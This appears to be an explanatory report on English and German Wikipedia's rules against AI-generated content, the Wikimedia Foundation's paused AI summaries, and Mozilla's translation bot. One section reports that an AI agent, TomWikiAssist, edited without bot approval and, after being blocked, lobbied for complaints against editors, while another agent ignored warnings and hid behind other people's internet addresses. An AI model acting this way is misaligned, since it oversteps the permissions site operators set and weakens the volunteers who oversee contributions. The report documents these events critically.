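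A failed proposal for a Wikipedia policy on large language models (LLMs) would have let editors use LLM text if they checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model had written it. If text broke these terms, other editors could have removed it without discussing it first. Such a rule depends heavily on honesty, because nobody else can see whether an editor has checked a reference, and people who paste in text they have not read are the least likely to disclose that they used an LLM.

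Some editors found the draft policies of these years too vague, and others found them too strict. In 2023, many thought an outright ban was too harsh because AI saved them work. Vucense's *Wikipedia Bans AI* quotes Ellia Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, who later blamed the failures on "addressing complex, large-scale issues at once". A comprehensive policy had to cover articles, discussions, images, translation and penalties, so anyone who disliked one part had a reason to oppose the whole.

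Editors had more success with narrower rules. By January 2026 they had prohibited AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. They had also adopted two rules on articles.

### WikiProject AI Cleanup and its list of signs

While the comprehensive drafts stalled, Lebleu and a few other editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who share one kind of work, and membership gives them no extra powers. The founders told 404 Media, in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, that they had noticed unnatural prose in articles and reproduced it with ChatGPT, which helped them identify the chatbot's catchphrases. By early 2026 more than 200 volunteers had signed up.

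Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing lists habits such as overusing "moreover", calling places "breathtaking" and using curly quotation marks where Wikipedia uses straight ones. The guide is public, whereas Stack Exchange keeps its list secret. People who want to disguise AI text can study the guide, but it also helps newcomers who review articles and lets accused editors see the basis for the accusation.

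林 (2026) points out in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the guide is advice, not policy, and that people sometimes write the same way AI does. Alex Lum, an administrator, told Information Age that many volunteers treat em dashes as evidence of AI, although Wikipedia's style calls for them.

An article can also have plausible prose and real references and still be wrong, so checking that the references exist is not enough. An AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French documents that did not support it. The French one was about a different organism.

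### The speedy deletion rule of August 2025

Editors usually discuss an article for about a week before an administrator deletes it, and AI-generated articles were arriving too fast for this process. A reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Another complained about how much time experienced editors spent cleaning up "lies and fake references".

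In August 2025 editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated pages immediately, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. The rule, known as G15, applies to pages that an LLM wrote and nobody reviewed. A page must show at least one of three signs:

1. It contains words that the chatbot meant for the person using it, for example an announcement that the requested article follows or a remark about when its training ended.
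2. It cites sources that do not exist, with links that never worked or book numbers that are invalid.
3. Its citations make no sense, for example because a source is older than the event it supposedly describes or deals with an unrelated subject.

An ISBN can help reveal a made-up citation. Its last digit is calculated from the others, so a number that a model has invented will be invalid about nine times in ten.

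A person who read the page carefully would have removed all three signs, so G15 does not cover an article that an editor drafts with ChatGPT and then checks line by line. People who wanted no AI text at all and people who used it carefully could therefore both support the rule. It also suits speedy deletion, which Wikipedia reserves for cases that hardly anyone would dispute. A suspicious style or a high score from an AI detector is not enough to delete a page under G15.

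G15 has become less useful as models have improved. Sage Ross is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which helps university classes edit Wikipedia. In the organisation's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that matching a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". G15 covers invented and absurd citations, but not relevant sources that fail to support the sentence, which are also harder to spot. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, G15's criteria seldom applied by June 2026.

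### Two sentences in November 2025

On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors promoted a two-sentence text on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) to a guideline (Willison, 2025). According to the guideline, LLMs can be useful but "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch".

The text was short enough to pass, but it did not mention adding AI-written sections to existing articles or using a chatbot to rewrite those articles. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), many editors regarded it as a placeholder. Over the following months, administrators received more and more reports about LLMs, and "editors were being overwhelmed", according to a comment quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

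### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and creating new ones, including "Long Bets" and "Scalable Oversight". On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. ForkLog reported that when an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, it replied that it was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent was apparently running on Anthropic's Claude model.

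The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that one editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the account stopped posting. Lebleu then blocked it as an unregistered bot. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked what the account had been for, and it answered at length on its talk page, which blocked users can usually still edit. It also named its alleged operator, whom IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies as Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent.

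An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The account instead posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked an uninvolved editor to file it on the account's behalf. Wikipedia then removed the account's access to the talk page. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one of the blog posts that followed: "What I know is that I wrote those articles."

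Some editors wondered whether the episode was a hoax by a person pretending to be a machine. One of them replied that this made no difference to what Wikipedia should do, and that anyone in the discussion could probably run an agent there undetected.

Wikipedia already had rules that covered TomWikiAssist. Bots have needed approval since 2002, and the November guideline barred AI-generated new articles. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* notes that the block came before the stricter ban. Finding such accounts was harder. Editors usually notice an unapproved bot because it edits very fast or often, but TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace and identified itself as an AI agent when asked. On 19 March, a day before Wikipedia adopted a new rule, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through other people's home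 internet addresses.

### The prohibition of 20 March 2026

Lebleu proposed the new rule, and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person using an LLM. The rule itself applies to both. In the version of 22 March, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models states that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". It has two exceptions:

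- Editors may ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after reviewing them, provided that the LLM adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, subject to a separate guideline. SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026) explains that the translator must be fluent in both languages.

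Reports differ on the size of the majority. Maiberg's 404 Media article gives it as 40 to 2, while Vucense gives 44 to 2. Adair mentions "more than 40 editors", which fits either. The 404 Media figure is probably safer, since Information Age also relies on it and Vucense is a less established source. The difference hardly matters, because about 95 percent were in favour on either count and the editor who closes an RfC weighs arguments as well as numbers. The small turnout is more striking, since fewer than 50 people settled a rule for everyone who edits the English edition.

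Editors soon narrowed the first exception. On 22 March the guideline allowed LLM-suggested "refinements", a word that could cover polishing every sentence in an article. By 27 March it allowed only "basic copyedits", according to the text reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Under the information page's strict interpretation, editors may use an LLM to correct spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally to make small changes such as splitting an overlong sentence, but anything that requires real rephrasing counts as prohibited rewriting. The page is explanatory and not binding, so editors may still argue about borderline cases.

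Editors may also use an LLM without putting its words into an article. They can ask it for ideas, for criticism of a paragraph, or to find places where an article contradicts itself. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models advises them on how to do this competently. They may not paste its text into a draft planning to fix it later.

The guideline also protects people who happen to write like a chatbot: "More evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions." It recommends looking at the person's recent edits and at whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies. At Stack Exchange, several weak signs together, which may include style, can justify removing a post. Wikipedia's warning is about sanctions against people, so editors can still remove a passage without sanctioning anyone.

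Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, welcomed the rule for its clarity and said editors had long disapproved of LLM text. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the rule's intent but thought it too lenient.

### The German vote

German Wikipedia had adopted a ban five weeks earlier, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 in favour and 108 against. Some opponents argued that such a sweeping rule should need a two-thirds majority, which would have required 211 votes, three more than the ban received.

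| | German Wikipedia | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | No text that an LLM has created or edited | No text that an LLM has generated or rewritten |
| Discussion pages | Same ban as for articles | Editors may hide obviously generated comments; help with grammar is allowed |
| Corrections | Spelling and grammar only | Basic copyedits, after human review |
| Translation from other editions | Allowed if fully checked | Allowed under a separate guideline |
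| Penalties | Permanent blocks possible for repeat offenders, on very clear evidence | Blocks possible for repeated misuse; style alone is not enough |

Even some supporters of the German ban thought it went too far in covering discussion pages. The argument for covering them is that editors make decisions there, and a person with a chatbot could flood a debate with arguments that nobody holds. But the ban also makes it harder for people who struggle with written German and want help putting a real opinion into words. The English edition's approach seems better here, since it discourages generated opinions but lets editors use AI to check grammar or translate an unfamiliar word.

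The English vote was nearly unanimous, but about seven times as many people voted on the German proposal, and a third of them opposed it. Some of the difference may arise because the proposals were not identical and English editors were tightening an existing rule. Still, the few dozen people who voted on the English proposal follow policy discussions closely and are unlikely to represent everyone who edits.

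At the time of the German vote, English Wikipedia was more permissive than the German edition and let editors add AI-written passages to existing articles as long as the text met the usual standards. Wikimedia Commons, the media library that all editions share, remains more permissive and accepts AI-generated files that have a clear educational purpose. Chinese Wikipedia has a clean-up project of its own, but 林 found that parts of it were still placeholders in October 2026.

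### The case against a ban

Many of the German opponents thought the rule could not be enforced. "Well-intentioned, but without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable," one of them wrote. They expected endless arguments over who had used AI. A ban mostly affects people who admit to using AI or hide it carelessly, but it can still be worth having because many people do admit it. The English information page mentions editors who had created many articles and, when asked, said that an LLM had written them.

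Less fluent writers have a stronger complaint. Someone who knows a subject well but writes poor English may use an LLM to correct spelling, but not to rephrase a clumsy paragraph. The translation exception does not help much, because it covers only articles that already exist on another Wikipedia and requires the translator to be fluent in both languages. The AskHistorians moderator who would let an expert write in German and have ChatGPT translate the answer was more generous. Under Wikipedia's rule, such an expert can write the article for the German edition and leave the translation to someone else, or write in imperfect English and hope that others will tidy it up.

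Editors have practical reasons to be cautious about translation. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, relied largely on low-paid contractors in poorer countries and had them copy articles into popular chatbots, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. Some of the translations contained errors that were not in the originals. The translation exception relies on people checking the chatbot's output. OKA's instructions also told contractors to do this, so requiring checks does not guarantee accuracy when people are paid to work through a list.

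Another objection is that Wikipedia should judge text by its quality and ignore how the author produced it. Wikipedia already requires every claim to have a reliable source and every article to be neutral. Readers would lose nothing from an AI-written article that meets those standards, and editors could delete one that doesn't without any rule on AI. The information page itself describes the ban as "not strictly necessary" for removing such text.

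The ban changes who has to check the text. Before it, an editor who wanted to remove a plausible AI-written article had to find specific faults in it, perhaps by reading every source. Now an editor can remove text solely because it is certain or nearly certain that an LLM wrote it, and anyone who wants to restore the text must show that it meets the standards. This seems a fair answer to the quality argument, because the person who chose to use the LLM should be the one to spend hours checking its text.

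Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that invented facts had become less common in newer models but were still "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). If models learn to cite sources accurately, checking their text will become quicker and the presumption against it will be harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. Some editors would still want to keep the ban, for reasons that don't depend on accuracy. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the problems AI would cause for Wikipedia, told Adair that it matters to editors that people write the content. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban's purpose as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

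### Enforcement since March 2026

The ban has not led to mass deletion by administrators. Editors can propose an AI-written article for ordinary deletion, and reviewers can move a new one out of the encyclopedia into draft space if somebody is likely to rewrite it. The information page says Wikipedia does not intend to rely much on speedy deletion. A count of G15 speedy deletions would therefore miss most of the cleanup, including every case where an editor removes a bad paragraph but keeps the article.

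The clean-up itself is slow. 林 describes the steps that the project's guide recommends:

1. Start with sentences that look suspicious and check whether their sources support them.
2. Find out who added the passage, if necessary with a tool that searches the article's history.
3. Look at that person's other recent additions, since the same problem may have spread to many articles.
4. Talk to the person, explain the rules and, if in doubt, ask whether they used AI.
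5. Take anything too large to fix alone to the AI noticeboard, a public page where other volunteers can help.

One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and their sources, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes.

Some checks now happen earlier. Since December 2025, a filter has logged edits that may contain AI-generated text, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that may come from a chatbot. On 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia switched on a warning for people who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's hidden formatting data, and the other editions got it two weeks later. The warning is better timed than Stack Overflow's general banner because it appears when someone pastes the text, but it will miss anyone who retypes the text or strips out the formatting.

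Wiki Education uses the commercial detector Pangram to screen its students' work. Before adopting it, staff ran it on years of old assignments, and it flagged none from before ChatGPT's release, a far better record than the detectors that Stack Exchange tested in 2023. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, says that every flagged text he has examined contained something its source did not support. This is some evidence for treating AI text as unreliable by default, but it would be stronger if he had checked unflagged essays as closely, because students also misread sources without AI.

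Instructors treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, and sometimes the student is innocent. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, traced some flags to AI-generated text that was already in the Wikipedia articles her students were editing. Editors have evidently not found all of the older AI text, and people who work on articles containing it now risk being blamed for it.

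The guideline sets no penalties of its own, but repeated misuse counts as disruptive editing, and administrators can block editors for that temporarily or permanently. Blocked editors can appeal, but an editor who has only been accused has less to appeal. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated content to an article they had mostly written themselves. The editor complained to the English edition's elected committee, which summarily dismissed the case, and to the Foundation's trust and safety team, which rejected it without giving a reason.

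The post gives one side of a dispute that was still going on, and the other editors may have had evidence that it leaves out. But the difficulty it describes is real. The rule against relying on style applies to sanctions, and an editor who is never sanctioned can still have a passage removed and lose some of their reputation. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so a person who builds up a text over many small edits leaves a record of writing it. Someone who writes offline and pastes in the finished article leaves no such record, and Stack Exchange's staff found in 2023 that many honest people work that way.

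## Wikipedia editors and the Wikimedia Foundation's AI features, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation prepared to test short AI-generated summaries at the top of English Wikipedia articles. The Foundation builds the software that displays the articles, but editors decide what the articles may contain, and the summaries involved both. Editors objected so strongly that the Foundation paused the test two days after announcing it, before it had started.

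### What the Foundation planned to test

The feature was called Simple Article Summaries. Aya, a language model from Cohere, had written summaries of about five sentences in simple language. For two weeks, a small percentage of readers on the mobile site would be able to opt in and open a summary from a collapsed box. Editors who looked up the plans put the share at 10 percent. In an earlier test, the summaries had carried an "unverified" label, meaning no editor had checked them.

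According to the Foundation's project page, *Simple Article Summaries*, much of Wikipedia is long and too difficult for the average adult. Volunteers already write simpler versions, such as the Simple English Wikipedia, but only in a few languages, and the work is repetitive for people who have already written the full article. The project was part of a wider effort to attract new generations of readers, which the Foundation describes on its page *Content Discovery Experiments*.

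The Foundation had some evidence that readers would like the summaries. Eight people tried a prototype in October 2024 and found it useful and trustworthy. That December the Foundation offered summaries to people who had installed a browser extension for experimental features. They opened a summary on 825 of the 10,198 page views where one was available, or about 8 percent. About three-quarters of the 101 who answered "Was this useful?" clicked yes.

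People who install an experimental extension are more curious about new features than most readers, and a reader who finds a summary useful has not necessarily checked it against the article. The planned mobile trial had the same weakness, because none of its targets concerned accuracy. The Foundation would have counted it a success if more than 4 percent of readers opened a summary and those readers did not read less of the site as a result.

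The Foundation had also consulted some editors. At a 2024 session at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, participants wanted editorial control over machine-generated text without much work in advance. Most groups preferred to correct or flag mistakes after publication. The Foundation's design broadly followed this advice, but the editors who objected in June 2025 wanted no unchecked text to reach readers.

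### What editors objected to

The Foundation announced the trial on 2 June on *Village pump (technical)*, the Wikipedia page where editors and staff discuss the site's software. Several of the first replies were little more than "yuck".

The announcement included a sample summary of the article on dopamine. An editor called Chipmunkdavis found that the article supported only the first of the summary's five sentences. According to the summary, dopamine creates a sense of pleasure, but the article describes this as a popular belief that pharmacologists no longer share. The people who tried the prototype in 2024 had also read a summary of the dopamine article. If it was the same one, their trust in it is concerning because it suggests that readers assume Wikipedia has checked whatever appears on its pages.

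Another editor asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the same article, and every point in its summary came from the article's introduction. Aya may therefore have been a poor choice, though the Foundation's preference for open models narrowed its options. But Gemini also made mistakes. When a third editor had it summarise an article they had written on Genghis Khan, they counted two errors in 162 words. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

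The dispute was also about who controls the text, which better models would not settle. Wikipedia articles already open with a summary, known as the lead, and editors may argue for weeks over one sentence of it. Editors have recorded dozens of agreements about the lead of the article on Donald Trump, some about individual words. The Foundation was proposing to put an AI-generated summary above the lead. "The foundation cannot dictate content," wrote Femke, an editor who agreed that many technical articles were too hard to read. Another editor pointed out that the community would ban any ordinary user who added AI summaries to every article against such opposition.

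Editors also feared for Wikipedia's reputation. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". Others thought people would hear about the trial on social media, conclude that Wikipedia had stopped checking facts, and never learn that the trial had lasted only two weeks.

The Foundation intended to let editors correct the summaries eventually, but several editors thought this made the plan worse because it would give them another backlog. Cryptic, an editor, recalled that volunteers had been left with a mass of automatically generated short descriptions of articles and, at least eight years later, were only starting to catch up. Reviewers of new articles were already spending their time on AI-generated drafts. Polygnotus, the most persistent critic, complained that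 volunteers would be correcting a commercial company's model for free.

A few editors defended the trial. TheDJ found it worrying that Wikipedia could not run a two-week experiment. WhatamIdoing, who had run surveys as part of a job, argued that readers and editors want different things and that only one in 500 registered editors ever posts on the village pumps. The discussion was a poor guide to what readers would have liked, but Barkeep49, replying to a similar point, said the roughly 85 participants probably represented the people who would have to check the summaries.

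### The survey and the pause

The Foundation was also surveying editors about how they would like to moderate AI summaries. According to the engineers' work log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Summaries* (2025), the survey went to 20 percent of logged-in users of English Wikipedia on 3 June. The survey worsened the dispute. Editors complained that it gave them almost no way to reject the summaries, and that one option made administrators responsible for them. The last question reversed the order of the answers, so some people nearly voted for the opposite of what they meant. Polygnotus found the survey link in the site's code and suggested filling it in hundreds of times, which others opposed because it would give the Foundation a reason to discard the results.

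On 4 June, about 17 hours after the survey went live, the product manager, Olga Vasileva, announced the pause. "It's clear we could have done a better job introducing this idea," she wrote, adding that the Foundation should have opened the conversation properly in March. She promised that no summary feature would reach the wikis without editors' involvement. *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025), an article in the editors' newspaper The Signpost, reports that the team paused the project after 11 days of discussion, but the date on Vasileva's message shows it was two days.

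Vasileva apologized for poor communication, but many editors replied that they wanted the idea cancelled rather than paused. Earlier notice would have reduced the anger, but it would not have corrected the errors in the dopamine summary. Chipmunkdavis argued that the Foundation should have caught those errors itself, long before it needed to inform anyone. Editors also first learned at this point about the browser test of the previous December. Soni and colleagues report that when editors checked the summaries from that test, they found inaccuracies and promotional wording.

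The summaries do not seem to have returned by late 2026. Ellia Lebleu, who later proposed the March 2026 ban on AI-written article text, suggested using the same box for simple summaries written by volunteers. Another editor warned that volunteer-written summaries would also need maintenance.

### A strategy that predicted the problem

The Foundation had published its AI strategy just over a month before the dispute. Albon and Zia wrote in *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first* that the Foundation had no intention of replacing human-curated knowledge with AI and would build tools for volunteers. TWiT's *Wikipedia's AI Strategy*, based on an interview with Leila Zia, the Foundation's head of research, mentions repetitive jobs that AI could help with, such as finding outdated references. The Foundation also wanted AI to help with translation and with introducing newcomers to editing.

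Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors* reports that the Foundation had considered investing in AI-written content but decided against it, partly because this could discourage existing volunteers. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* quotes the strategy's warning that new content "will overwhelm the capacity of the editors to moderate them" if the Foundation invests in it first. Cryptic and others made the same argument against the summaries in June.

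The strategy did not permanently rule out AI-generated content, and the team working on the summaries had started in 2024 with a different task, keeping readers interested. The Foundation was therefore trying to serve both readers and editors, who wanted different things, and its plan for readers created work for editors.

The Wikimedia Foundation's other AI projects have caused less conflict. During the dispute over the summaries, an editor familiar with the Foundation's plans said that it was preparing only one other AI feature, Tone Check, which prompts people to reconsider promotional or biased wording while they edit. In September 2026, Wikipedia introduced a warning about pasted chatbot text, which also appears to the person editing. Neither feature shows readers AI-generated text, and both could save reviewers some work. Several opponents of the summaries had asked for this kind of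 help, such as a tool to find the articles whose leads most needed simplifying.

### Fewer readers and more crawlers

The Foundation had good reason to worry about losing readers, because AI services use Wikipedia to answer questions that people once visited the site to answer. Human traffic has fallen by 8 percent while visits from AI companies' bots have grown, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), a report on an interview with the co-founder Jimmy Wales. Wales, who sits on the Foundation's board, called the fall significant but "not catastrophic", and said that the site does not depend directly on traffic because it is funded by donations.

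The bots also cost money to serve. The abstract of a Stanford HAI talk, *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots*, links the growth of large language models to an increase in incidents affecting the Foundation's infrastructure. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), Wales says AI companies should "pay their fair share" because "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money". He adds that Wikipedia is beginning to block badly behaved crawlers.

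Companies can pay for better access to Wikipedia's content through Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was among the first customers in 2022. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and the French developer Mistral AI have since signed up, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Reddit also sells AI developers access to volunteers' writing, but anyone can copy Wikipedia's text for free, so Enterprise customers are mostly paying for the way it is delivered.

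Some editors resent working unpaid for such companies. Shortly before the dispute over summaries, editors discussed on a village pump whether they had "become free labor" for AI's owners. Yet the Enterprise agreements do not seem to have provoked a revolt comparable to the one over summaries. Wikipedia's licence has always allowed commercial reuse, and when one editor complained about companies changing the text as they pleased, Polygnotus replied, "This is what you signed up for." The agreements also give editors nothing new to check, and the money helps run the site.

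Credit is a more sensitive issue because chatbots often use Wikipedia without naming it. In a 2026 bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation announced guidelines and a software tool to help developers credit volunteers' work and invite people to take part. The bulletin also mentions a 25-day reading challenge in Wikipedia's apps, a less contentious way to attract readers than AI summaries. In October the Foundation also entered the New York Times's copyright case with OpenAI and Microsoft. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) describes the Foundation's brief as an attempt at a compromise between publishers and AI companies.

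### Why the Foundation gave way so quickly

The Foundation backed down in two days, while Stack Exchange took eight weeks to settle with its strikers and Reddit never withdrew its fees. Frey and Schneider's guess that non-profit hosts treat users more like citizens would explain this difference, and the Foundation had no advertisers to satisfy. But the Foundation also gave up very little, since the trial was short and had not begun, whereas Reddit's moderators wanted the company to forgo income.

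The Foundation's own history is a better test, because it has never sold advertising but has not always yielded to editors. In 2014 German Wikipedia's editors changed the site's code to hide MediaViewer, a new way of displaying images. The Foundation responded with "superprotect", a setting that stopped even administrators from editing the page that held the code. It has since abandoned superprotect. In June 2025, when some editors asked whether they could hide the summaries in the same way, another editor recalled the episode.

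A platform funded by donations still needs readers. Wales is right that a visit earns the Foundation nothing by itself, but the Foundation asks for donations in banners on Wikipedia's pages, and people who get their answers from a chatbot don't see them. One aim of the early research on AI summaries was to find out whether they could keep readers coming back, which an advertising company would also want to know. However, donors may give partly because they trust Wikipedia as the work of people, so the damage to its reputation that editors warned about could also reduce donations.

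Editors' control over content probably explains more. They cannot vote down software, and the few with access to the site's shared code could have hidden the summaries but not removed the program that displayed them. One person who explained this warned that even hiding them would be a major escalation. But the summaries would have appeared in the most prominent place in articles that editors consider theirs to write, and Vasileva accepted that any such feature needed editors to moderate it. By June 2025 many editors had said they would not do this work, and some had threatened to leave. The Foundation could have turned on the summaries without their consent, but it had nobody else to check them.

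Editors have less influence over decisions that do not depend on their labour. In June 2026 The Signpost (2026) reported that the Foundation had disbanded Community Tech, a team that developed tools at volunteers' request. This was hard to reconcile with a strategy of building technology for editors, but the Foundation decides which software teams it employs.

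## Disputes at Mozilla, iNaturalist and GitHub, 2025 to 2026

Wikipedia's editors objected to AI summaries in June 2025, before the Wikimedia Foundation had shown any to readers on the mobile site. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was already publishing machine translations in several languages when the leader of its Japanese support translators resigned that November. Also in 2025, species identifiers on the nature site iNaturalist protested a grant for generative AI, and software maintainers asked the code-hosting site GitHub to let them refuse text written with its AI assistant. These people do work similar to moderators', checking other people's contributions on a site they don't own, though few call themselves moderators.

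### How Mozilla's translation bot works

Mozilla's support site, known as SUMO, explains how to use Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. Volunteers translate its articles from English. Mozilla announced machine translation for them in August 2025 and switched it on for Italian and Spanish in September. The procedure, according to Mozilla's *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?*, is as follows:

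1. When an English article is ready for translation, a program called SumoBot translates it automatically.
2. The bot also works through articles that nobody has translated or whose translation is more than six months behind the English. It handles up to 12 of these a day in each language.
3. Each translation waits seven days, during which volunteers can approve it, submit a better version or reject it.
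4. If nobody acts, the site publishes the translation with a label saying that AI produced it.
5. Translations of archived articles skip the wait and appear immediately.

Because of the fourth step, Mozilla's translators lack the leverage that Wikipedia's editors had as the only people available to check the AI summaries. Mozilla's system publishes each text whether or not anyone has checked it, so translators who stop reviewing delay it by a week at most.

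Mozilla's *Understanding Machine Translation automated review process* explains that the label appears only on translations the system approved by default. A volunteer who approves the bot's text after a quick glance therefore removes the reader's only warning.

### The end of the Japanese team

The leader of the Japanese translators, who goes by marsf and had contributed for more than 20 years, announced on 4 November 2025 that the community was disbanding. Mozilla had introduced SumoBot in Japanese on 22 October without the translators' agreement, and the bot had since replaced more than 300 articles on the live site. Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla's Japanese SUMO Community* quotes marsf as calling this "mass destruction of our work".

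According to the announcement, translations of archived articles went through immediately and other translations after 72 hours. Linuxiac combined two separate complaints when it wrote that the bot approved archived articles within 72 hours. marsf objected to the shorter wait because the team had used such updates to train newcomers. By the second half of November, volunteers were discussing a seven-day wait, so Mozilla had apparently lengthened it, though perhaps not because of the resignation.

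marsf also complained that the bot ignored the team's translation guidelines, without naming the rules it had broken. These were probably the style guides that mar (2016), in *スタイルガイドの改訂*, announced on the Japanese translators' mailing list. They cover spelling, terminology and tone, down to whether to write "Web" in Latin letters or Japanese characters and when to add a long-vowel mark to a term. Readers would understand a help article that got these details wrong, but a bot that mixes conventions leaves the site inconsistent, and someone has to go through it article by article.

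If the bot was already limited to 12 backlog articles a day, it could have replaced about 156 backlog articles in the 13 days before the resignation. Many of the 300 were therefore probably archived articles, which matter less to readers, or articles whose English version had just changed. The site keeps earlier revisions, so the team's work was recoverable. But a translator would have had to find and restore each replaced article, and the bot could replace it again after the next English update.

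On resigning, marsf stopped contributing, prohibited the use of past translations to train SumoBot or other AI, and asked Mozilla to remove them from anything its AI had already learned. Other Japanese volunteers were free to continue as individuals. marsf did not make the demands to Mozilla a condition for returning, so the resignation was what Hirschman calls exit, whereas Stack Exchange's strikers had stopped work to bargain.

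The terms about training may have had little practical effect. A commenter pointed out that the articles carry a Creative Commons licence, the same obstacle that protesters met on Stack Overflow when they tried to withdraw their answers from OpenAI. SumoBot also reportedly runs on Google's Gemini, through a paid service that does not train on the text it receives. If so, Mozilla had nothing of marsf's to remove, and volunteers' corrections do not train the bot, so volunteers may have to correct the same mistake after every update.

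### Mozilla's answer

A Mozilla employee expressed regret for how marsf felt about the new workflow and offered to "hop on a call". Most commenters in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, thought the reply was evasive because marsf had already listed specific grievances in public. One defended it, arguing that staff could not fix a breach of "our translation guidelines" without knowing which ones. Others answered that Mozilla should have known the guidelines before switching on the bot, and could have switched it off while it found out.

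Mozilla held a call with its volunteers about translation on 19 November. In replies to *Community call* (kelimutu, 2025), several volunteers asked for the right to turn the bot off in languages with active teams. Mozilla refused. *Mozilla Support Update*, which summarizes a critic's account of the call, reports that Mozilla confirmed that the American English article is the master version and that the bot will overwrite local additions by design.

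Michele Rodaro, who maintains the Italian translations alone, had the most detailed objections. Rodaro found the bot's translations of new articles quite accurate, but said its updates changed sentences nobody had asked it to change. It had also deleted a link that explained the word "tenant" to less experienced readers. To preserve such additions, volunteers are supposed to put them in the English article, which does not suit explanations that only Italian readers need.

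The opposite problem came up when a volunteer added a note to an English article saying that "Junk" had become "Spam" in Thunderbird's menus. The note didn't apply to languages that had used their own word for years, but the bot would translate it into those languages too. Someone suggested a code to mark text that should appear only in English. The volunteer asked how a person writing in English would know when to use it.

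Rodaro had also recruited two new translators, who lost interest after training because the bot translated each article within seconds. "What do I do with the new localizers? The bot's proofreaders?" Rodaro asked. This objection is more serious than the errors, because a better model would make the problem worse. The easy articles that beginners might practise on are the ones a machine translates best.

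As a compromise, one volunteer proposed giving the local team seven days to translate an article before the bot did. Mozilla would still have had every article translated, about a week later, and could have made exceptions for urgent ones. Staff promised a form for collecting suggestions. There is no sign in Mozilla's published rules that it adopted the seven-day wait. Mozilla did say that updates now preserve existing translations of menus and buttons, which addressed one of Rodaro's complaints.

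Mozilla does let the volunteer who manages each language request machine translation for the text inside Firefox itself, and it publishes the criteria for getting it. The company can evidently run an opt-in system, so its refusal to offer one on the support site was a choice about priorities.

Mozilla's priority was keeping articles up to date. *What's up with SUMO* (2026) reports that the share of current content in Mozilla's main languages rose from 38 to 96 percent. This is a large benefit for readers, who might otherwise follow instructions for a menu that no longer exists, but the figure does not measure whether the translations are correct.

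The same review shows no general exodus of contributors. Excluding the bot's work, they submitted 4,807 revisions in languages other than English in the second half of 2025, up 37.5 percent on the first half. The number of authors rose by more than half to 314, while the number of reviewers fell by 6 percent to 45. Mozilla presents the increase as a sign of commitment. That may be partly true, but the total also includes any revisions that repaired the bot's work.

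The totals also don't show that a few people do most of the translating. The five most active contributors made 3,208 of those revisions, or two-thirds, and Rodaro made 819 of them. The other 309 authors averaged about five each. A language can therefore lose nearly all its experienced reviewing when one person leaves, while Mozilla's count of contributors barely changes.

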